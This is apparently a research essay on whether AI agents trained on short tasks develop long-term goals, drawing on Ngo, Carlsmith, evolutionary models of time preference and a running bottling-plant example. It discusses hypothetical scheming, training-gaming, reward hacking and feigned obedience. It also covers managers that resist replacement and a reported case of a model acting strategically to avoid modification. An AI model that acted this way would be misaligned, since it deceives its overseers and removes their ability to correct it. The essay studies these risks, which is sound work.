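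An intelligent agent can disregard the differences between things that are alike at a high level. The bottling manager needs a concept of a crate that covers both brown bottles and green ones, and the same concept probably covers a thousand crates in a warehouse abroad. An agent might also transfer its attitudes from simulated objects to their real counterparts. Ngo asks his readers to imagine being pulled out of a simulation into a real world much like it. They would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships, despite having learned that all their previous meals were software. Or the goal could extend because of how the agent frames it: an agent that always earned reward by accumulating resources might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible. (Agents that compete in training might similarly go on trying to beat each other at a much larger scale.)

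These routes don't all extend a goal in the same way. Moving from simulated crates to real ones changes which objects the goal is about, but doesn't determine how long the manager will care about them. A goal of shipping as many crates as possible extends further into the future, because next year's crates add to the total unless something excludes them.

Developers often rely on such extensions. Kokotajlo gives the example, which Carlsmith returned to in a 2024 essay, of a company that trains a language model to be harmless using short conversations. If a user asks for help with building a bomb, the company wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A simple rule against helping with bombs would be enough for this case, but a company that wants good judgement about harm in unfamiliar cases is asking for something closer to a concern about harm ten years away.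 Ngo also expects researchers to aim for longer horizons deliberately, since an AI that runs a company has to choose between actions by their effects over years or decades.

### Whether a goal without a limit is simpler

The 2020 commentary on Ngo's essays discussed the example of a person's concern for their tribe. In a small band that lived from season to season, wanting the tribe to flourish and wanting it to flourish for the next few decades would have led to much the same behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that we should expect the open-ended goal because it is simpler, as a time limit is one more thing to specify. Garfinkel doubted that this was generalisation at all.

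This doubt has some merit. If people's concern for the tribe never had a time limit, and they merely lacked any way to affect its distant future, then their opportunities grew but their goal stayed the same. The difference matters for testing AI agents. A good enough test during training might reveal a goal that was unlimited all along, but it couldn't reveal one that extends only once the agent acts in the real world, because that goal doesn't exist yet.

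Carlsmith describes a similar argument, that goals don't have time limits by default and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work. In his example, a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care about the solution when the time is up. Some people likewise discount the future only to the extent that it is uncertain or beyond their influence.

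How much this proves depends on what counts as simple. A neural network doesn't store its goals as English sentences, so "ship crates" isn't necessarily a simpler goal than "ship crates until six o'clock". A manager that can see a clock may already have learned that nothing after six earns anything. The one-legged robot that threw itself forward as time ran out had learned to act on such a limit. Training can teach a time limit when it affects which actions score best. The simplicity argument is strongest where the limit never makes a difference, as in the coin room before anyone installed the savings box.

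Simpler goals may have only a small advantage in training. Carlsmith uses *scheming* to mean that a model performs well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* he accepts that goals that lead to scheming can be simpler, in some sense, than goals that don't, but he gives this point little independent weight. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail, whatever its goals are. A simpler goal therefore simplifies only the connection between a concept and the model's motivation, and Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do substantially outweighs this benefit.

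### Goals that stay in their context

Ngo's example of the cup and the table, from the discussion under *AGI safety from first principles*, supports a different picture. He gave a second example there, in which somebody wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting one by 1 per cent by ordering ten. Even if money didn't matter, most people would never consider this, because they are thinking "get a coffee" and not "ensure with maximum probability that I have coffee". The goal isn't important enough for them to extend it beyond its usual setting. Some people are like this about all their goals, and Ngo asked why an AI couldn't be as well.

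A commenter suggested that such a goal might be giving way to a stronger one, as when a person dying of thirst forgoes cake to look for water. Ngo replied that he meant a goal that is itself defined only in a small-scale setting. The difference matters for safety. A bottling manager that wants to buy up its competitors, but cares more about obeying the law, would try to buy them if that preference weakened or if it found a legal way to do so. A manager whose goal never covered competitors would not have this desire.

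The same commenter asked whether an AI would need common sense to recognise that the context had changed, and whether this assumed that the AI was already aligned. Ngo thought it might be hard to train AIs without common sense, since a model that learns to follow instructions will only do well if it understands what people mean by them. He also suggested that minds might not extrapolate to crazy edge cases by default. But the first reason is about competence, and a manager could fully understand that its owners meant one plant and ordinary methods while still having a goal that includes neither restriction.

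The two bottling managers that earned the same score in the simulator make a test case for both pictures. One has a goal that extends to crates in general, while the other has a goal that stays tied to the kind of shift it learned on. In the real plant, they part ways:

| What happens in the real plant | Goal extends to crates in general | Goal stays tied to the familiar shift |
|---|---|---|
| The motors begin to wear | Slows the line to preserve them | Runs them hot until they fail |
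| A competing plant comes up for sale | Borrows money to buy it | Doesn't treat it as part of the job |
| The owners plan to replace the manager in year three | Has a reason to prevent this | Has no reason to interfere |

The manager with the context-bound goal leaves its owners in control, but it ruins their motors. A company that lost its motors this way would presumably retrain the manager on longer runs or instruct it to think ahead. Commercial pressure may therefore work against context-bound goals even if short training produces them.

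Any useful agent must extend its goals somewhat beyond its training. A manager trained on simulated crates, for example, has to recognise real ones to ship anything. But a goal can extend to new objects without extending to longer periods. The manager could run a plant for six years and aim each day only to fill that day's orders.

A company might try to get the benefits of both by combining a long-term goal with rules about acceptable methods. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* acknowledges a standard worry that an AI with at least some long-term aims may turn to the nearest strategy the rules don't block. For example, the manager that isn't allowed to borrow money to buy its competitor might persuade the owners to do it.

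### The case for broadly-scoped goals

In a 2022 paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann made the stronger claim that AI systems will learn some broadly scoped goals as they become more generally capable. One of their examples is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human ratings to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. They also pointed out that people's desire for approval, which once concerned a small circle of peers, now sometimes extends to the whole world or to later generations. Developers also have incentives to train for broad goals directly, because they want AIs that can act as chief executives or do original science.

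InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions mostly in English but also follows them in French, so a learned tendency can extend beyond the cases that produced it. But "broadly-scoped" covers long timeframes as well as wide ranges of tasks, and the French result is evidence only about tasks. A model can follow instructions in both languages without having any goal that concerns what happens after it answers.

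*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a sympathetic but critical review of the paper, accepts that future AIs will probably have goals more general than their training tasks. However, the paper's conclusion about risks to human civilisation requires AIs to have broader goals than most people do, and the review finds no convincing argument that they would. It describes the human evidence as a single ambiguous case. An AI trained to be a chief executive might only behave like one, making forecasts and strategic plans to keep a supermarket chain profitable without developing nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains.

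The review also argues that an agent has reason to gather only as many resources as its final goals require. A man who wants to be a good father needs resources to look after his children, but not all the resources there are. A manager that has to fill 400 crates a day has a reason to secure enough bottles for 400 crates, with some to spare. It has a reason to secure every bottle in the country only if it wants to fill unlimited crates or make absolutely certain of filling the 400. The second case is like the ten coffees example, so the review's argument partly depends on AIs having the relaxed attitude to certainty that Ngo thought possible but was unsure about.

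The review also describes a pessimistic scenario in which no AI starts out with a broad goal. Many AIs each pursue something local, such as running a shop or improving other AIs, and they gradually come to dominate the economy. Broadly-scoped goals then arise because firms find it profitable to hand control to unified AI planners. The review doesn't claim that this is the most likely future. But if the scenario is roughly right, goals could become longer-term because of how companies organise their AIs, and the way a single network generalises from its training might matter less than Ngo and colleagues suggest.

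### Long-term goals that arise by themselves

Carlsmith sorts the origins of beyond-episode goals by how they relate to *training-gaming*, in which a model understands its training process and deliberately aims at whatever that process rewards. Some long-term goals might develop independently of training-gaming and lead to it only later, while others might develop because they lead to it.

The independent kind could arise before a model has *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its training works. The coin collector might learn to want coins over all time without knowing that other episodes exist. When it later discovers that training could change this goal, it may decide that scoring well is the best way to keep the goal and collect coins more freely afterwards. Alternatively, a model could understand its training for some time without gaming it. Carlsmith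 imagines an AI scientist in this position whose goals keep changing until it wants to understand as much about the universe as it can, which gives it its first reason to game its training.

Training may first produce a mix of habits, impulses and vague likings that happen to bring in coins, rather than a clear short-term goal that later loses its deadline. The model might later reflect on this mix, try to make it consistent and conclude that it "really wants" as many coins as possible over all time. A few people have arrived at very long-term goals in a similar way, by thinking about ethics. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since many people do demanding intellectual work without ever reflecting like this, while others reflect and still choose to focus on the near future.

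Carlsmith is probably right to be cautious. If the bottling manager's habits all come from one-day shifts, then "do each day's work well" and "ship as many crates as possible for ever" would both make them consistent. Reflection would have to add the longer horizon, perhaps through a philosophical preference for treating all times alike. Carlsmith also worries that his constant talk of episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are. That worry and the uncertainty about how models keep track of time both count in favour of a longer horizon.

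### Long-term goals that training favours

The dependent kind of long-term goal would arise when training extends a short-term goal because the longer-term version earns more reward. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to help honestly with science, but it learns to satisfy its own curiosity within each episode. Curiosity sometimes distracts it from the task, so it loses reward. Training could correct this by making the model want what the developers want, or by extending its curiosity far beyond the episode. In the second case, the model would have a reason to suppress its curiosity for now, earn full reward and protect its chance of satisfying that curiosity later. Either change would recover the lost reward, and Evan Hubinger has argued that training may make the second.

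Gradient descent has difficulty turning a short horizon into a long one because it improves a model through tiny changes, each of which has to raise the reward. Let h be how far ahead the model's goals extend, and let T be how long it will be before the model has a realistic chance of escaping further modification. While h is shorter than T, gaming the training doesn't advance the model's goals, so lengthening h a little doesn't improve its score. It may even lower the score by diverting computation to planning for the future. The benefit appears only when h passes T. If h is one day and T is six months, the gradient doesn't reflect that benefit.

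Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems unlikely that any tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him devote his life to the distant future. A person's goals aren't stored in a separate slot where someone could swap one for another and have all his abilities immediately serve the new one, and a model's may not be either. Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule the mechanism out. A large network has an enormous number of parameters to adjust, and intuitions about what small improvements can't achieve have a poor record. For example, people have thought that eyes could not evolve.

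A mixed case looks more plausible. Suppose a long-term curiosity arises as one weak drive among many and causes a little training-gaming. That gaming earns some extra reward, so training strengthens the mechanisms behind it, which leads to more reward, and so on, with every small step increasing reward. Carlsmith would still class this goal as independent, since training didn't create it. The savings box example suggests where such a weak drive could come from. An agent that gave later coins a weight of 0.3 never used the box, so its interest in the future never reduced its reward.

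If training can create long-term goals, it matters less whether goals that lead to scheming are common. Training would produce a suitable goal, even an extremely ambitious one, because only such goals bring the reward. But it might equally produce a goal that leads to training-gaming without making the model want power. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its developers to get pay rises and performs well because it expects good performance to earn them some.

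### How likely scheming is

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, where scheming means that seeking power for itself or other AIs is a substantial part of why a model performs well in training. The estimate is for a model that is coherently goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level, and was trained on a diverse range of long-horizon, real-world tasks. It applies to training with the standard methods of the time (next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback).

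So the figure is not an estimate for agents that train only on short tasks, and Carlsmith suggests shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to reduce the risk. The probability of a beyond-episode goal must be at least as high as the figure, because a schemer needs such a goal and several other things. He expects the risk of scheming to rise as models become more powerful.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2024, after experiments in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus behaved strategically to avoid modification, Carlsmith concluded that ordinary training does not reliably keep a model's concerns within a time limit. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In regular training environments, this reasoning contained no traces of scheming, even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers had not pressed it to make its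 reasoning look harmless. The post argues that the reasons for comfort in Carlsmith's report only partly explain this.

These findings are compatible because a model can behave differently in routine training than in a situation that gives it something to protect. The absence of scheming is also weaker evidence about how far ahead a model's goals extend than about whether it schemes, because a model might care about what happens next year and never think of using its training to influence that outcome.

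### Goals from imitation, forecasts and trade

Language models can also acquire long-term goals from the text they learn to predict. Suppose the bottling company asks a model to run the plant as a famous industrialist would. If the model can sustain the imitation, it will pursue the industrialist's thirty-year ambitions. The model does not have to extend a one-day goal to do this, so Ngo's remark that large-scale goals require generalisation applies less well here. The model could also adopt such a character without being asked, even after further training on short tasks.

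If someone objects that the model would only be playing a role, Carlsmith suggests asking whether that limits what the role can predict about the behaviour that matters. A shopkeeper can still hire an actress who plays a thieving shop assistant, because she doesn't steal in real life. But if an AI manager would still act on the industrialist's ambitions when a competitor really came up for sale, calling this a role doesn't protect its owners.

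Rewarding an agent based on forecasts can also give it a long-term goal. Suppose an engineer inspects the plant after every simulated shift and scores the manager on how many crates the plant now seems likely to ship over the next year. A manager that makes the same forecast as the engineer and acts on it will score well, so training reinforces choosing actions for their expected effects over a year. The manager could learn to want to ship crates over the year or to want the engineer's approval. As long as the engineer's forecasts are right, a manager with either goal gets the same reward, as the two coin collectors did before the savings box. But if the manager can see a mistake in the engineer's forecast, it will exploit the mistake if it wants approval, and give up some reward to ship more crates if it wants crates.

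A manager with a one-day goal may also act for the future because someone rewards it today for doing so. A supplier could offer 200 extra bottles today if the manager makes sure that payment arrives next Friday. The manager wants the bottles, so it sets the money aside and arranges the transfer, even though it doesn't care what happens on Friday. To an observer, this looks like long-term concern. A manager may also help tomorrow's manager because it believes yesterday's manager reasoned the same way, so that its own decision to help makes it more likely that yesterday's manager helped it. Plain gradient updates would discourage such help whenever it reduced the day's reward, but the Q-learning agents that cooperated with their past selves show that not every algorithm applies that pressure correctly.

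### Which motivations selection favours

The *behavioural selection model*, proposed by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, puts many of these possibilities in one framework. It considers "cognitive patterns", the parts of a model's thinking that drive its behaviour, and asks which of them cause themselves to be selected. A pattern that leads to well-rewarded actions in training is more likely to survive and have influence once developers deploy the model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names some prominent candidates:

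- *Fitness-seekers* want that influence for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want it as a means to long-term power, which they can use for almost any long-term goal.
- *Kludges* want a collection of things that happened to go with being selected in training, such as flattering the user or making a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers.

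If one way of behaving in training is better than all others, the best versions of these patterns all behave that way, and their differences appear after deployment. In the bottling plant, a fitness-seeker might want the highest score at the end of each shift and look for new ways to get it, including tampering with the scoreboard. A schemer would run the plant well until it could take control from the owners. A kludge might like full lorries, short queues and green lights on the control panel, and would probably do nothing very coherent if the owners replaced the panel.

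These motives also differ in time scale, though the category doesn't fully determine it. Schemers have long-term goals by definition. A fitness-seeker that wants reward on the current task may care about only a few minutes, while one that wants influence throughout deployment has to care about months or years. Kludges, which are mixtures of motives, have no fixed time scale, but one tuned to short tasks is unlikely to competently pursue a plan unlike anything in training. The follow-up post therefore argues against treating all *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, as the same problem. As its abilities grow, a model that cheats on tests because it coherently wants reward is more worrying than one that cheats out of a narrow habit.

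The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. According to the post, motivations will probably keep changing after training, particularly once AIs have better memory, can learn continually and can communicate effectively with other copies of themselves. Much of what people want comes from culture, and something similar could happen among AIs. For example, if a bottling manager left notes for its successors, it might begin to care in the plant's second year about how the plant does in its fifth, even though none of its simulated shifts had taught it to.

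## What human evolution shows about long-term concern

Some people spend their lives trying to change the whole world through science, business or politics, and a few hope to have an effect that lasts for centuries or millennia. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that natural selection never significantly favoured people for caring about what would happen in several centuries' time, or on the other side of the world, yet such concerns appeared anyway. Ngo takes this as a reason to worry that AIs trained on short tasks might also develop ambitious long-term goals.

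The precedent depends on its premise about natural selection. In models by economists and anthropologists, selection did favour some concern for the future.

### How much patience natural selection should favour

In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, the economists Robson and Samuelson (2008) begin with the simple case of a large population. Each year, everybody has the same chance S of surviving, and the population grows by a factor φ. Genes influence when people have children, and the genes that spread are those whose carriers' descendants multiply fastest in the long run.

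A child born t years from now counts for less than a child born today, for two reasons. The parent has to live long enough to have it, which has probability Sᵗ. By then the population is also φᵗ times as large, so one child makes up a smaller share of it. The later birth therefore has a weight of (S/φ)ᵗ, which means a yearly discount rate of

ln φ − ln S

or population growth plus mortality. Estimates based on modern hunter-gatherers put yearly mortality during human evolution at between 1 per cent for ten-year-olds and 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds, with average population growth close to zero. The model then predicts a discount rate of 1 to 4 per cent a year.

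People want food, shelter and status, and selection shaped how they trade these off over time. Robson and Samuelson don't assume that people calculate which tradeoffs best serve reproduction. In Ngo's terms, reproduction is the design objective, and the desires for food, shelter and status are the agent's own goals.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, included help for later generations. He considers a mother who can use some resource now or save it until her daughter reaches the age that she is now. The daughter has a one-half chance of carrying any rare gene that made her mother save, so the gene spreads only if saving at least doubles the benefit. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at rate p, the break-even rate is

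i = (ln 2)/T + p

Each generation halves the weight given to a benefit to a descendant. With no growth and a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the weight falls by 2.4 per cent a year. A benefit to one descendant 300 years from now would count about 1/1,300 as much as the same benefit today.

Rogers also found that young adults should be the least patient. A 20-year-old woman should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at about half what it would be worth to her now, an average discount rate of 3.2 per cent a year. Over a five-year wait, the rate should be 5.9 per cent a year. Uncertainty about prehistoric death rates matters little here, because high mortality goes with high fertility in a population of constant size, and the two effects nearly cancel.

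The exact figure of 2.4 per cent is doubtful. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, support the biological approach but argue that Rogers's interest rate doesn't follow from it. A 20-year-old mother who saves for her newborn daughter has to wait 20 years for the daughter to reach her own age, and a 30-year-old mother has to wait 30. The savings must double in that time to offset the daughter's relatedness of one half. This takes 3.5 per cent a year for the younger mother and 2.3 per cent for the older one, so no single rate lets both break even. Rogers also gave all children of the same age the same evolutionary value, although a child with savings has better prospects than one without. These objections don't affect the factor of one half for relatedness.

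### How patient people are

People in experiments are much less patient than the models predict. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of annual discount rates as high as 12 to 20 per cent. Havranek, Matoušek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined many laboratory and field experiments and found an average of 33 per cent after correcting for publication bias.

Robson and Samuelson attribute part of the gap to risks that strike everybody at once, such as droughts and epidemics. Suppose a population grows by 2 per cent in ordinary years, but a famine kills half of every age group about once every 35 years. In the long run the population doesn't grow. A parent who delays having a child still falls behind the neighbours by 2 per cent a year, and since the famine halves both families, it doesn't help the parent catch up. Selection therefore favours discounting at the ordinary growth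 rate plus ordinary mortality. Modern hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 per cent a year, so this might raise the predicted discount rate to 3 to 6 per cent or somewhat higher.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly rate | Value today of 100 units due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality, with no population growth | 1–4% | 46–82 |
| Mortality, with 2% growth between disasters | 3–6% | 31–55 |
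| Rogers, saving for a daughter | 2.4% | 62 |
| Higher estimates cited by Robson and Samuelson | 12–20% | 3–10 |
| Average found by Havranek and colleagues | 33% | 0.3 |

A constant yearly discount rate doesn't describe people very well, because many also give extra weight to rewards they can have immediately. Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimate in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* that any delay reduces the value people place on money by about 6 per cent, and on other rewards by 25 per cent, on top of ordinary discounting.

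These experiments mostly measure how willing people are to wait for their own rewards, which may have little to do with their concern for the distant future. At a discount rate of 33 per cent a year, a trillion pounds in a century's time would be worth less than 50 pence today. Some people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which they would not do if they applied that rate to everything, yet the same people may be impatient about a small payment next month. Similarly, an AI bottling manager that always preferred reward today to more reward tomorrow might still have a long-term goal about something else, and testing it only with delayed rewards would not reveal that goal.

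### What selection left for people to extend

The models complicate Ngo's comparison because natural selection has no reset. In a simulator that runs one-day shifts, the plant's third year has zero weight, but a gene that helps its carrier's great-grandchildren becomes slightly more common as a result. Each distant descendant has only a tiny weight, but the number of descendants grows as the weight shrinks. In a population of constant size, a person has on average two surviving children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so the total weight is roughly the same in every generation. Something that benefited all of a person's descendants in 300 years' time, and nobody else, would therefore have full weight despite the delay.

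Our ancestors had hardly any way to benefit people centuries ahead, which is probably why selection did so little to shape concern about them. Ngo's premise therefore holds, but people took a smaller step than it first appears. Somebody who cares about the year 2500 may have extended a concern that already reached a generation or two ahead. An AI trained on one-day shifts would have to extend its concern further.

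It isn't clear how many people have taken even this step. Ngo writes only of "some people" who want to influence the world over such periods. Many long projects don't need participants who care about the long term. A mason on a cathedral that took 200 years to build could have worked just for his wages while the church kept the plan.

Some long-term concern surely comes from culture. People who worry about the next thousand years have often met the idea in a religion, a political movement or a book. Saving also seems to depend on more than inherited patience. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) discusses an early evolutionary model in which parents discount later generations only for population growth. People save less than that model predicts, and how much they save differs between regions.

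Rogers's model of patience leaves out culture. One objection is that culture shapes people's patience and natural selection doesn't. Rogers mentions a possible reply, that the capacity for culture itself evolved, so people tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway. He thinks neither the objection nor the reply is entirely correct, and that leaving out culture makes a model's predictions worse where culture matters, though perhaps only slightly. The reply is reasonable for saving for one's children, but less convincing for concern about strangers in a thousand years, which doesn't help pass on the genes of the person who has it.

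Groups might also be more patient than their members. In *A biological theory of social discounting* (2014), Robson and Szentes assume that private saving evolves through selection between individuals, and public saving through selection between groups. Under that assumption, private capital has to earn at least 2 to 3 per cent more than public capital, so a society would accept long-term public investments that its members would reject for themselves. This result also requires the substantial assumption that selection between groups was strong enough to shape such choices.

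If much of people's long-term concern comes from culture, the human case is better evidence about AIs that learn from human writing, or from one another, than about a manager trained only in a simulator.

### Influence without a long-term plan

Long-term goals may also explain less of human history than we might expect. Ngo points out that humanity took over the world without anyone needing to plan centuries ahead, because many individuals each expanded their own influence a little, for instance by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. Evolution also gave people useful short-term drives, including a drive for power itself, so it is hard to know how often people seek influence because they have worked out that it would serve a larger goal. For example, a politician may want promotion to carry out plans for the next century, or may simply enjoy being in charge.

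Humanity's dominance is weak evidence that intelligent agents acquire large-scale goals. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on agents having only short-term goals, because many agents that each take slightly more control could transform the world without any of them intending to.

Paul Christiano sees human motives as a mixture. Some resemble natural extensions of evolutionary fitness, such as wanting children even in circumstances people's ancestors never met, or caring about leaving a lasting legacy. Others, perhaps including a love of crossword puzzles, seem to be accidental by-products. Christiano expects AI motives to be a similar mixture, with some goals extending what training rewarded and others depending on chance or the design of the network.

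On this view, a long-term interest in crates would be a fairly predictable result of training a manager to ship them, while an interest in the long-term state of green lights on the control panel would be much harder to foresee. Christiano also thinks machine learning may differ from evolution, because developers who wanted goals to generalise could choose training methods that make this much more likely.

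### Whether evolution resembles training

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison with evolution is worthless for most questions of this kind. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead because human abilities did, but his reasons also apply to goals. The animals in a generation together take many billions of learning steps during their lives. When they die, what they learned is lost. Differences in reproductive success slightly change the mix of inherited traits, and the next generation starts learning again.

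Evolution adjusts the genome, which contains no finished goals. The genome builds a brain that finds some things pleasant and others painful, and a person's goals form over years of experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that chooses the actions. Suppose a child's interest in the next century meant they got less food every afternoon. Evolution could select against that interest only through the number of descendants the child eventually left, while training could make a similarly harmful behaviour less likely after a single episode.

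Pope concludes that "X happened in evolution" gives no valid reason to expect X in machine learning, because details peculiar to evolution explain why X happened. He allows that this might not hold for every X. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that such a strict standard would rule out almost every argument from analogy, since the mechanism is never quite the same.

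In the discussion of that response, Pope returned to the example of EVO-Inc, an imaginary car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. In Pope's view, EVO-Inc looks like other car makers, but its behaviour has such different causes that they can learn nothing from its results.

Both have a point, and which point matters more depends on whether long-term concern reduces the reward. Long-term concern could spread among our ancestors partly because it rarely affected how many children they had. Similarly, in the one-day simulator, gradient descent has nothing to correct, however quickly it works, if a long-term goal never makes the manager lose a crate. Where long-term concern does reduce the reward, Pope's distinction matters a great deal, because training can respond much faster than natural selection. The evolutionary precedent is therefore most relevant to training in which short-term and long-term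 goals lead to the same behaviour.

Learning within a lifetime may resemble reinforcement learning more closely than evolution does. The brain responds to rewards that arrive within seconds or days, yet some people come to care about the next century. But other people often reward them for this concern immediately. A donor who pays for a library gets thanks at the opening ceremony, long before most of its readers are born. The engineer who scored each shift on a forecast of next year's crates gave the bottling manager the same kind of reward. So human learning is not a clean example of a long-term goal arising from purely short-term feedback either.

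### What one case can establish

The human case shows that a process that put little weight on the distant future can produce agents that care about it, but it gives much less information about how often this happens. Let f be the share of such processes that produce long-term goals, and suppose every value of f between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first. If one process drawn at random turns out to produce long-term goals, the probability that f is below one half falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the probability that it is below one tenth falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

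That would be a large change from a single observation, but people didn't pick human evolution at random. They study it because it produced them. If Pope is right, it doesn't even belong in the same set as neural network training.

How common long-term goals look also depends on which species are counted. Of the millions of species evolution has produced, only humans are known to plan for centuries, so long-term goals look extremely rare. But humans may also be the only species able to imagine the next century, and if only species with that ability are counted, long-term goals look almost inevitable.

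The billions of people alive today aren't separate cases, because they share an evolutionary history and much of their culture. Still, individuals produced by the same process can differ widely. Many people take little interest in the distant future, while a few devote their lives to it. Copies of an AI model would probably vary much less. If a company uses copies of one model to manage a thousand plants, and that model cares about the next century, all thousand copies are likely to start out with the same concern.

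## Whether competition is needed to make agents attend to large-scale outcomes

Humans, the only species known to plan for centuries, evolved through natural selection, which is a competition. AI training doesn't have to involve rivals. A company could train an AI alone in a simulator to manage a bottling plant, sell it with no competing product on the market, and put it in charge of the only such plant in the country. If agents need rivals before they attend to large-scale outcomes, this AI should never start to care how the plant does in its third year.

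Rivalry can enter at several points. Managers may train in the same simulator and bid against each other for glass. Software companies may compete to sell managers to bottling firms. Once the managers are at work, the bottling firms, and perhaps the managers themselves, compete for contracts and money. These processes select different things over very different periods:

| Who competes | What survives | Over what period | How long-term goals could result |
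|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training | Parameters that beat rivals before the reset | One episode, repeated many times | Rivalry learned in small contests carries over to large ones |
| Developers | Models that customers pay for, and the methods that produced them | Months to a few years | Customers want long jobs done, and developers correct faults they find late |
| Deployed systems and the organisations that use them | Whoever keeps hold of money and influence | Years to centuries | Patient organisations slowly outgrow impatient ones |

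### Rivals in the simulator

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo expects the pressure towards agency to depend on the kind of training, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He expects it to be weakest for a system that only processes information, such as a language model that learns to predict text and answer questions. He can imagine such a model answering questions that no human can answer while having none of his six traits of agency. The pressure is stronger for a single agent in a complex simulated world, where agents that think about effects over long periods generally do better. It might be stronger still in a complex world full of competing agents, because each one gains by considering more plans, over a longer timescale, than its competitors.

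Suppose two bottling managers share a glass supplier whose stock runs out in the late afternoon. A manager that looks one hour ahead will lose to one that looks three hours ahead and buys up the stock in time. That manager will lose to one that looks four hours ahead. Training would lengthen the managers' plans up to closing time but no further, because the episode then resets and unused bottles vanish. Competition gives both managers more reason to plan to the end of the episode, but not to care about what happens afterward.

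A lone manager could learn the same foresight from a simulator in which glass takes six hours to arrive. Ngo acknowledges that challenges from the environment could play a similar role to challenges from other agents. But rivals become harder to beat as they learn, so a programmer doesn't have to invent each new difficulty, such as the six-hour delay. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves benefit from this because their opponent is always at about the right level.

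Ngo also expects the most interesting behaviour in such training to come from interactions between agents rather than directly from the reward. Agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might form coalitions, invent ways to communicate or develop theories of the simulated physics to gather more of it. The developers would want those skills and care very little about the food. But training would also reinforce any motive that helped in nearly every contest, such as an interest in amassing resources.

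That motive might later extend to much larger settings, and Ngo suggests that the wish to beat a rival might too. The goal "have more glass than the other manager" has no time limit, and no fixed amount of glass will satisfy it as long as the other manager keeps buying.

Suppose the developers now train this agent a little further to run a company, and penalise it for hoarding resources. It could lose its interest in resources, or it could work out that obeying for now will get it more of them later. Ngo thinks the second is more likely, because it requires only one more inference, while losing the goal means undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time. A commenter objected that teaching the agent to obey people would have the same flaw, since it might obey only to protect what it already wanted. Ngo hoped that starting to teach obedience a fifth of the way through training,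 instead of near the end, would make a large difference.

Ngo's argument assumes that the agent's goal already extends beyond the end of the further training. A manager that only wanted to beat its rival by this evening would gain nothing from pretending to obey for years. So the argument explains how a long-term goal might survive correction, but the goal still has to become long-term through generalisation, as it would in an agent that trained alone.

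Competition can also make agents less patient. Suppose two plants, each managed by an agent, share a tank holding 100 units of water, and a spring doubles whatever is left by evening. An agent with sole use of the tank can wait and get 200 units. But if a rival can drain the tank at noon, waiting may leave the agent with nothing, so both will learn to pump immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only when rivals can't take what the agent has saved. Ngo likewise thinks that competition within a group of AIs might increase *short-term* influence-seeking, because each member has learned to pursue influence in order to beat the others. He adds that the effects of interactions among many agents are very hard to predict, and that among humans they included altruism.

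Agents can compete without sharing an environment. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training made some learners give up immediate reward for more reward later, although each learner had its own copy of the environment and competed only to be copied. This form of competition can lengthen the period over which training selects, whereas putting two managers in one simulator and resetting it every evening does not.

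### Whether prediction alone would be enough

A system that only makes predictions is the hardest case for the view that agency comes with intelligence. Ngo thinks agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and that it won't arise unless training selects for it. He compares a highly capable question-answerer to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful processing but isn't very goal-directed on its own.

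He finds some support in *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that machines often find it easiest to do what people find most complex, and hardest to do what people find simple. Scientific research is difficult for people, while wanting things takes no effort. If the paradox holds here, it might be easier to build an AI that does science than one that has desires like ours. Understanding the world and changing it may seem closely connected only because our ancestors survived by acting on what they understood.

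Ngo also gives an argument on the other side. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment. If AIs can reach a similar level only by doing the same, a system trained purely on prediction may never become intelligent enough to test his claim.

A predictor with more computers makes better predictions, but training can reward a plan to get them only if the predictor can carry it out during training. Ordinary pretraining never allows this, so even strong selection for accuracy wouldn't produce a power-seeker this way. The model might still imitate the ambitions of people described in its training data, but selection for accuracy wouldn't have favoured those ambitions over any other trait it learned to imitate.

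If developers let the predictor run searches, choose its own data or pay for computing time, acquiring resources would improve its forecasts within an episode, and training could reinforce this. The predictor would then be an agent acting in a complex world, even though it had no competitors.

### Why developers might want long-horizon agents

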